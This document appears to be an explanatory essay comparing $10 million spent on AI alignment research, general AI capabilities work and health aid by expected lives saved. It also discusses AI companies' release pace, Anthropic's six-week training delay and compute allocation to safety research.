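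The same $10 million would add 2.5–7% to a year's safety funding, but only 0.001% to AI investment. However, safety research may need something other than money. Cotra suggests that the value of joining a field often rises at first as the field grows, because a very small field has no mentors, no experienced people to hire and no audience. In 2021 she thought empirical alignment research was still at that stage. If the field has since outgrown it, more funding would help less than this comparison suggests.

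### Who sets the pace

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI endorsed the essay. The companies still kept releasing products. In the second week of October alone, Anthropic released a new small model, OpenAI began rolling out a new ChatGPT interface and Google announced an AI agent for office work. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, industry insiders told Mills (2026) that the AI race may be impossible to reconcile with safety.

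Anthropic went further in November. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, it postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if the work wasn't good enough by then. He still considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI. At that rate, Anthropic would make about as much progress in six weeks as it made in twelve weeks a year earlier.

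The table compares the delay with the other changes in pace discussed so far.

| Change | Effect on later milestones | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million of average AI investment | 5 minutes sooner | Share of $1 trillion, without diminishing returns |
| A method that speeds up the field by 1%, found six months early | 2 days sooner | Hypothetical example |
| Christiano's work at OpenAI | A few days sooner | His own guess |
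| Release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks sooner | Christiano's estimate |
| Release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks sooner | The commenter's estimate |
| Six-week delay at one leading company | 0–6 weeks later | Depends on how close its rivals are |

The last row has a wide range because companies can replace one another too. If the leader delays by D weeks and its nearest rival is L weeks behind, the world reaches the next level later by the smaller of D and L. A company that isn't in the lead doesn't change the date by waiting, unless others follow its example. In the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. But if rivals are that close, they can soon make up for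 one company's delay. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei's plans, notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18.

A delay that applied to every company would be much harder to offset. Six weeks is 11.5% of a year, so even without diminishing returns, making up for it would take about $115 billion of average AI investment. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a newly trained frontier model can help build its successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety research. One critic, the co-founder of an AI video company, objects that the plan gives enormous power to a regulator whom nobody has aligned, and favors companies that can afford the lawyers. A funder who cares mainly about pace could still affect it far more by making such a rule slightly more or less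 likely than by paying for research. Changing the probability of a six-week, industry-wide delay by one percentage point shifts the expected date by about ten hours.

Investors also have considerable control over the pace of AI. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) cites a November survey in which 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the largest AI spenders to announce a cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to increase their capital spending. Fitzgerald, however, expects the four companies to spend about $1 trillion in 2027 unless the industry slows down. Investors don't always punish a company for waiting, as Anthropic's share price rose almost 16% on the day it announced its delay.

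Companies can also do more safety research without slowing down. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between capabilities research, safety research and customers. If the company takes the extra computing power for safety from customers, they get worse service for a while, but new abilities arrive on the same dates. Taking it from capabilities research gives safety researchers more time before each new ability arrives, but leaves the world exposed for longer to the risks at each level.

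In Gan's main scenario, taking computing power from customers early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also slowed capabilities research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. These figures depend on how effectively computing power can be used to improve safety, which is what skeptics of automated alignment research dispute. But if companies moved just 1% of the $1 trillion to safety research, it would receive $10 billion, at least 25 times Longterm Wiki's estimate of the whole field's annual funding.

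## A worked comparison of two grants

Suppose a funder can spend $10 million on either alignment research or general capabilities work, and counts only people alive today. The funder can compare the two grants with each other, and with an ordinary health charity, by the expected number of lives each would save. Several inputs are guesses, so the example illustrates how the arguments combine and which guesses matter most. It doesn't estimate what a real grant would achieve.

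| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| People alive | 8.2 billion | Sourced |
| Risk of AI catastrophe | 20% | Assumed |
| Total alignment spending so far | $3 billion | Rough estimate from sourced totals |
| Fall in risk when that total doubles | 1 percentage point | Assumed |
| AI investment per year | $1 trillion | Sourced |
| Deaths per day | 170,000 | Sourced |
| Extra risk from a year's acceleration | 1 percentage point | Assumed |
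| Social return to a dollar of research | $5 | Sourced, for ordinary research |
| Cost of saving a life through health aid | $5,000 | Sourced, as a round figure |

### What the alignment grant buys

In 2022 a commenter on the EA Forum criticized an estimate of one alignment researcher's impact for dividing the whole field's chance of preventing a catastrophe by the number of people in it. A field of 500 people probably has much more than half the chance that a field of 1,000 has, so one more person adds less than the average. The commenter suggested assuming that each doubling of cumulative effort cuts the risk by a fixed percentage, perhaps 5–10%. If the risk is 20%, a 5% cut lowers it by 1 percentage point.

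For a grant of x dollars, this gives

lives saved = N × ρ × log₂(1 + x/E)

where N is the number of people alive, ρ is the fall in risk per doubling and E is what everyone has spent so far.

E has grown quickly. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists eleven grantmakers whose AI safety grants total about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. That is several times Longterm Wiki's estimate for the whole field. The sums are rough because some of these funders give to one another. They include policy work but exclude AI companies' and governments' own spending on safety. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate of $9 million for 2017. If spending grew at a steady rate between 2017 and 2025, cumulative spending by the end of 2026 would be about $3 billion.

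A $10 million grant is then 0.0048 doublings, which cuts the risk by 0.0048 percentage points and saves about 390,000 lives in expectation. If E were only $200 million, a plausible figure for one year's spending not long ago, the same grant would be 0.07 doublings and would save 5.8 million lives. The field's growth has therefore removed more than 90% of the grant's value, but the grant still looks extremely good at roughly $25 per life saved.

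That depends on ρ, which nobody has measured. One way to check an estimate is to see what it implies about the past. Total spending has doubled seven or eight times since 2017, so a ρ of 5% per doubling implies that alignment research should already have removed about a third of the risk. Someone who thinks the field has achieved almost nothing that would matter for superintelligence should use a much lower figure. A further hundredfold increase in total effort, or nearly seven doublings, would cut a 20% risk only to about 14%. Someone who thinks that much work would probably solve the problem should use a higher figure.

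The smooth curve is also an assumption. Another commenter pointed out that returns might rise over some range, because an organization may be able to do what even a brilliant researcher could not do alone. A particular $10 million could then achieve nothing, or it could complete a team that achieves a great deal.

### What the capabilities grant buys

By the earlier estimate, the grant brings AI progress forward by about five minutes, during which around 620 people die. If superintelligence has an 80% chance of going well and preventing nearly all deaths, the grant saves about 500 lives in expectation. But if each year of acceleration raises the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, the grant also causes about 820 expected deaths, for a net loss of about 320 lives.

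The 1 percentage point is also a guess. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* notes that people have put a lot of effort into predicting when advanced AI will arrive and apparently much less into how the date affects the risk. One forum commenter thinks that a well-timed slowdown of five years or less could halve the risk. If the risk is 20%, that is a reduction of at least 2 points per year of delay. Another commenter doubts that even a long delay would reduce the risk by more than a tiny amount. By the waiting rule, acceleration does no net harm to people alive today if each year of it adds less than about 0.6 points to the risk.

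The grant also has ordinary benefits before superintelligence arrives, such as better software. At a social return of $5 per dollar, these are worth $50 million, mostly to people in rich countries. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Charles Jones (2025) reports that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so $50 million is worth about five lives.

A different method gives a similar answer. In *All of CarlShulman's Comments + Replies*, Carl Shulman, who writes about AI risk and charity, reports that grantmakers consider a dollar of cash for the global poor about 100 times as valuable as a dollar of consumption in a rich country, and a dollar of bed nets more than 1,000 times as valuable. On that basis, $50 million of extra income for rich people does as much good as $50,000 of bed nets, which saves about ten lives. The figure would be higher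 if more of the benefits reached poor countries, for example through a cheap medical tool.

### Health aid as the alternative

The charity evaluator GiveWell (2021, updated November 2025) estimates the cost of saving a life through four kinds of program, ranging from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for malaria nets. These figures are averages for grants made from 2022 to 2024, rounded up to the nearest $500. At these costs, $10 million saves between 1,800 and 2,900 lives, or 2,000 at $5,000 each.

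The next $10 million may do less good. GiveWell illustrates this with a hypothetical charity that can save 200 lives with its first $1 million, in the areas with the most malaria, and another 250 with the next $2 million. The average cost is about $6,700 per life, but someone who gives after the first million pays $8,000 per life. GiveWell also expects its real grants to become less cost-effective over time, perhaps quickly if donations grow fast.

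| Use of $10 million | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| Alignment research | 390,000 |
| Health aid | 2,000 |
| General capabilities work | −310 |
| – earlier end to most deaths | 500 |
| – extra risk of AI catastrophe | −820 |
| – ordinary benefits of research | 5 to 10 |

Jones makes a similar case for spending heavily on AI risk, and his argument gives no weight to future generations. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's average income in the United States. He also compares AI with Covid, when the country in effect gave up about 4% of its output to reduce a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. These figures show how much it would be worth paying to remove the risk, but not how much of it a given payment removes, which is again ρ. By Jones's standard, a $10 million grant is worthwhile if it saves one American life, but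 a funder who could give to health charities instead should require it to save 2,000 lives.

### Changing one input at a time

Health aid becomes the better choice if alignment research is much less productive than the example assumes, with ρ below about 0.005 percentage points, a two-hundredth of the assumed value. Doubling all alignment work would then cut a 20% risk to 19.995% at best. People who expect current research to be useless against superintelligence may well believe ρ is this low, but merely being pessimistic about the field isn't enough to justify such a low value. Even then, general capabilities work isn't the better grant, because in the example it does more harm than good.

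A capabilities project could be much more effective than average AI spending, for example by discovering a method everyone can use. A project 100 times as effective brings AI forward by nearly nine hours, and one 1,000 times as effective by about three and a half days. If acceleration adds 1 point of risk a year, these projects lose 32,000 and 320,000 lives, so greater effectiveness makes the grant worse. If acceleration adds no risk, they save 50,000 and 500,000. In that case, the capabilities grant overtakes health aid when it is about four times as effective as average AI spending, and overtakes alignment at about 800 times. The widely shared training method in the earlier example is about 500 times as effective, so it beats health aid but not alignment.

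Speeding up the leading country might even lower the risk. Shulman argues that if the United States slowed down alone, China would catch up, and the closer race would leave both countries less room for caution when it mattered most. He accepts that China, with less reason to hurry, might slow down too, but thinks this is less likely.

Shulman's argument can't justify the capabilities grant for a project of average effectiveness, because five minutes of acceleration couldn't lower the risk enough to save 390,000 people. For a project 100 times as effective as average, each year of acceleration would have to lower the risk by about 4 percentage points. The argument also applies only to progress that widens the lead, and rivals can copy a published method. Shulman would want the leaders to take a year or two for safety testing if competition allowed it, so he doesn't favor speed for its own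 sake.

Capability gains might help mainly by making alignment researchers more productive. To match the alignment grant, the capabilities grant would have to do as much for alignment as $10 million spent on it directly. Alignment research receives $1.8 billion a year, so the grant would have to raise a year's output by about 0.56%. Average AI spending falls far short of that. Even on the generous assumption that better models double alignment researchers' output every year, having each model five minutes earlier is worth about $12,000 of extra alignment research a year.

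A project on a selected skill, such as conceptual reasoning, has a better chance. If $10 million spent on that skill raised the year's alignment output by 1%, it would do as much for alignment as $18 million of direct funding and save about 710,000 lives. Each day by which the project brought general AI forward would cause about 89,000 deaths, after subtracting those that earlier AI prevents. The project would save more lives than the alignment grant if it accelerated general AI by less than about three and a half days. The 1% is hypothetical, but a team could try to measure it by giving alignment researchers the old and new versions of a model.

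The expected losses are larger when future people are counted. Hazem, a university student choosing a career, estimated in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (April 2026) that about 90 billion present and future people are at stake. The estimate assumes 3.3 billion births per generation, a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI ends civilization, and a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe is permanent. With 90 billion people instead of the 8.2 billion alive today, in expectation the alignment grant saves 4.3 million lives and the extra AI risk from the capabilities grant takes 9,000.

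Shulman warns that such estimates often go wrong by many orders of magnitude, because people look for arguments that yield enormous numbers only for the option they favor. There is such an argument for general capabilities work too, since Bostrom expects advanced AI to reduce other threats to civilization. If those threats carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, having a successful superintelligence five minutes earlier saves about 700 people, far fewer than the 9,000. On these assumptions, a year of acceleration does no net harm if it adds less than about 0.14 percentage points of AI risk.

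| Input | In the example | Break-even value | What happens there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in risk per doubling of alignment effort | 1 point | 0.005 points | Alignment equals health aid |
| Total alignment spending so far | $3 billion | $600 billion | Alignment equals health aid |
| Extra AI risk per year of acceleration | 1 point | 0.6 points | Capabilities grant does no net harm |
| The same, counting 90 billion people | 1 point | 0.14 points | Capabilities grant does no net harm |
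| Social return to a dollar of capabilities work | $5 | $2,300 | Capabilities equals health aid |
| Effectiveness of the capabilities project, if acceleration adds no risk | Average | 800 times average | Capabilities equals alignment |
| Fall in risk per year of acceleration, for a project 100 times average | None | 4 points | Capabilities equals alignment |
| Rise in a year's alignment output from the capabilities grant, ignoring acceleration | None | 0.56% | Capabilities equals alignment |
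| Acceleration from a selected skill that adds 1% to alignment output | Not included | 3.5 days | Selected skill equals alignment |
| Acceleration from the alignment grant itself | None | 4.4 days | Alignment does no net good |

### Inputs that move together

The table changes one input at a time, but some inputs depend on the same facts. In a forecasting tournament that Hazem cites, superforecasters (people with excellent records at prediction) gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while experts gave it 3%. If the total risk is only 0.38%, a year's acceleration is unlikely to add a whole percentage point. If the effects of alignment work and acceleration both shrink in proportion to the risk, the alignment grant saves about 7,500 people and the capabilities grant about 600. The alignment grant still saves more people than health aid, but less than four times as many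 instead of almost two hundred times. The capabilities grant now does good on balance, though less than health aid.

The value of health aid also depends on the future of AI. Hazem argues that if AI wipes out malaria and poverty within a few years, a child whom a charity saves today might have survived anyway. If AI kills everyone, the charity has given the child only a few extra years. After weighing these possibilities against a future in which advanced AI takes longer, Hazem counts a donation to GiveWell's charities at 74% of its usual value. That would reduce the 2,000 lives saved to about 1,500.

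The 74% figure should be treated with caution, because a forecaster pointed out that Hazem had wrongly attributed a 0.75% estimate of AI risk to the forecasting group Samotsvety, whose 2022 estimate was 25%. Hazem now endorses the calculation only as a demonstration of what skeptical assumptions imply. The discount also leaves out a point in favor of health aid. On Bostrom's assumptions, a child who survives malaria may live long enough to benefit from a successful superintelligence, and so gain far more than an ordinary lifetime.

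Other funders' decisions can matter more than any of this. GiveWell explains that if a donor pays for a program GiveWell was going to fund, it moves its own money to the next best program. The same could happen with alignment, where Coefficient Giving supplies more than half of the 2026 total in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* and also gives heavily to health. If it would otherwise have paid for the same alignment project, and it spends the savings on malaria nets, then the $10 million has in effect bought malaria nets. To avoid this, a funder has to look for alignment projects that others have turned down or haven't noticed, and those may be worse than average.

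### Alignment work that makes things worse

The example assumes that alignment research helps on average. Replying to Hazem, Michael Dickens writes that much past safety research probably did harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, thinks the whole difficulty is making the effect positive. In his view, even worthless research does harm because it distracts people, and exaggerating its success gives them false hope.

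Another reply to Hazem quotes the default settings of a model by the research group Rethink Priorities. These settings give a small alignment project a 96.4% chance of having no effect. Any effect it does have is 70% likely to be good. If good and bad effects are equally large, the project has 40% of the value it would have if every effect were good. In the example, this would reduce the expected gain from 390,000 lives to about 160,000. The gain would fall to the level of health aid only if the chance of a good effect were barely above 50%.

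A funder who cares only about the expected number of lives saved would still choose alignment. But because any effect has a 30% chance of being harmful, a cautious funder might prefer the near-certainty of saving 2,000 people, or pay first for research into which alignment projects are likely to backfire. Dickens recommends something similar for careers. He would want anyone entering the field to explain why safety work has done harm in the past and how they will avoid repeating it, and he thinks this matters more than adjusting a model's inputs.

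Acceleration is the easiest of these harms to add to the example. Three days of acceleration, in line with Christiano's guess about his early work at OpenAI, would cause a net loss of about 270,000 lives, about two-thirds of what the alignment grant gains. An alignment project that spread as widely as training on human feedback did would therefore need large benefits to be justified, and the funder can't assume that a project is harmless because its budget is small.

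### What a researcher's fit changes

A researcher choosing between the two fields also has to consider personal fit. Hazem cites a study of Norwegian universities in which the more productive half of researchers produced almost 85% of the output, nearly six times as much per person as the other half. Hazem also assumes that a new safety researcher gets credit for only 30% of their work, because someone else might have taken the job and done it equally well.

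Neither adjustment is large enough to close the gap between alignment and health aid in the example. If acceleration does net harm, someone brilliant at capabilities research but mediocre at alignment does more damage by following their talent. If acceleration is harmless, capabilities work could be the better career for a few exceptional people who might discover methods 800 times as valuable as average spending, though most people can't tell in advance whether they belong to that group. Personal fit matters much more when choosing between fields of similar value, such as alignment research and preventing pandemics, because a factor of six could easily decide the choice.

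### Dividing money between moral views

With the original inputs, a funder doesn't have to decide whether future people count, because the alignment grant saves more people either way. But if doubling alignment effort cuts the risk by only 0.001 percentage points, the alignment grant saves about 400 people alive today, fewer than the 2,000 saved by health aid. If all 90 billion people count, it saves about 4,300, more than health aid.

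An uncertain funder could give each moral view a weight and add up the results. With these numbers, the whole $10 million should go to alignment if the impersonal view gets a weight above 41%, and to health aid otherwise. The weights hardly matter if the future is much larger. At today's rate of 132 million births a year, Beckstead's expected future of 10 billion years would contain more than a billion billion people. A weight of one in 40 million on the impersonal view would then be enough to send all the money to alignment.

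Adding up also requires a common unit, and the choice can change the answer. Suppose the funder thinks a future person is equally likely to matter as much as a living one or only a thousandth as much. If the funder uses a living person's value as the fixed unit, a future person is worth about half a living person on average. If the funder instead uses a future person's value, a living person is worth about 500 future people on average, so a future person is worth only a five-hundredth of a living one. The same beliefs give results that differ by a factor of about 250.

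Shulman describes this problem, known as the two-envelope problem, for comparisons between people and animals. Dickens suggests giving half the money on one assumption and half on the other. Michael St Jules, who used to work at Rethink Priorities, is very skeptical of adding up across moral theories. He considers the comparisons arbitrary and objects that a tiny chance of enormous stakes can override everything else. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks it would be a big mistake to treat the gap between the worst and best outcomes as equally important on every theory, because the gap looks natural only when people write it as 0% to 100%.

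Large funders do divide their money between causes. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced a one-off increase from the $175 million originally committed for the year. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expects Coefficient Giving to spend about the same amount on AI safety. A funder who accepted the example's inputs and simply added up lives would send all its money to alignment until total spending on alignment reached about $600 billion. Coefficient Giving may split its budget for reasons such as doubts about the inputs or a shortage of good alignment projects.

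If the funder splits the $10 million between the two views, each half buys about half of the benefit that the full sum would buy on that view. Each half goes to the option that is best on its view, so general capabilities work gets money only if it is best on at least one of them, and in this example it isn't. It would come first for someone who counts only existing people, thinks acceleration adds no risk and has found a project at least 800 times as effective as average AI spending.
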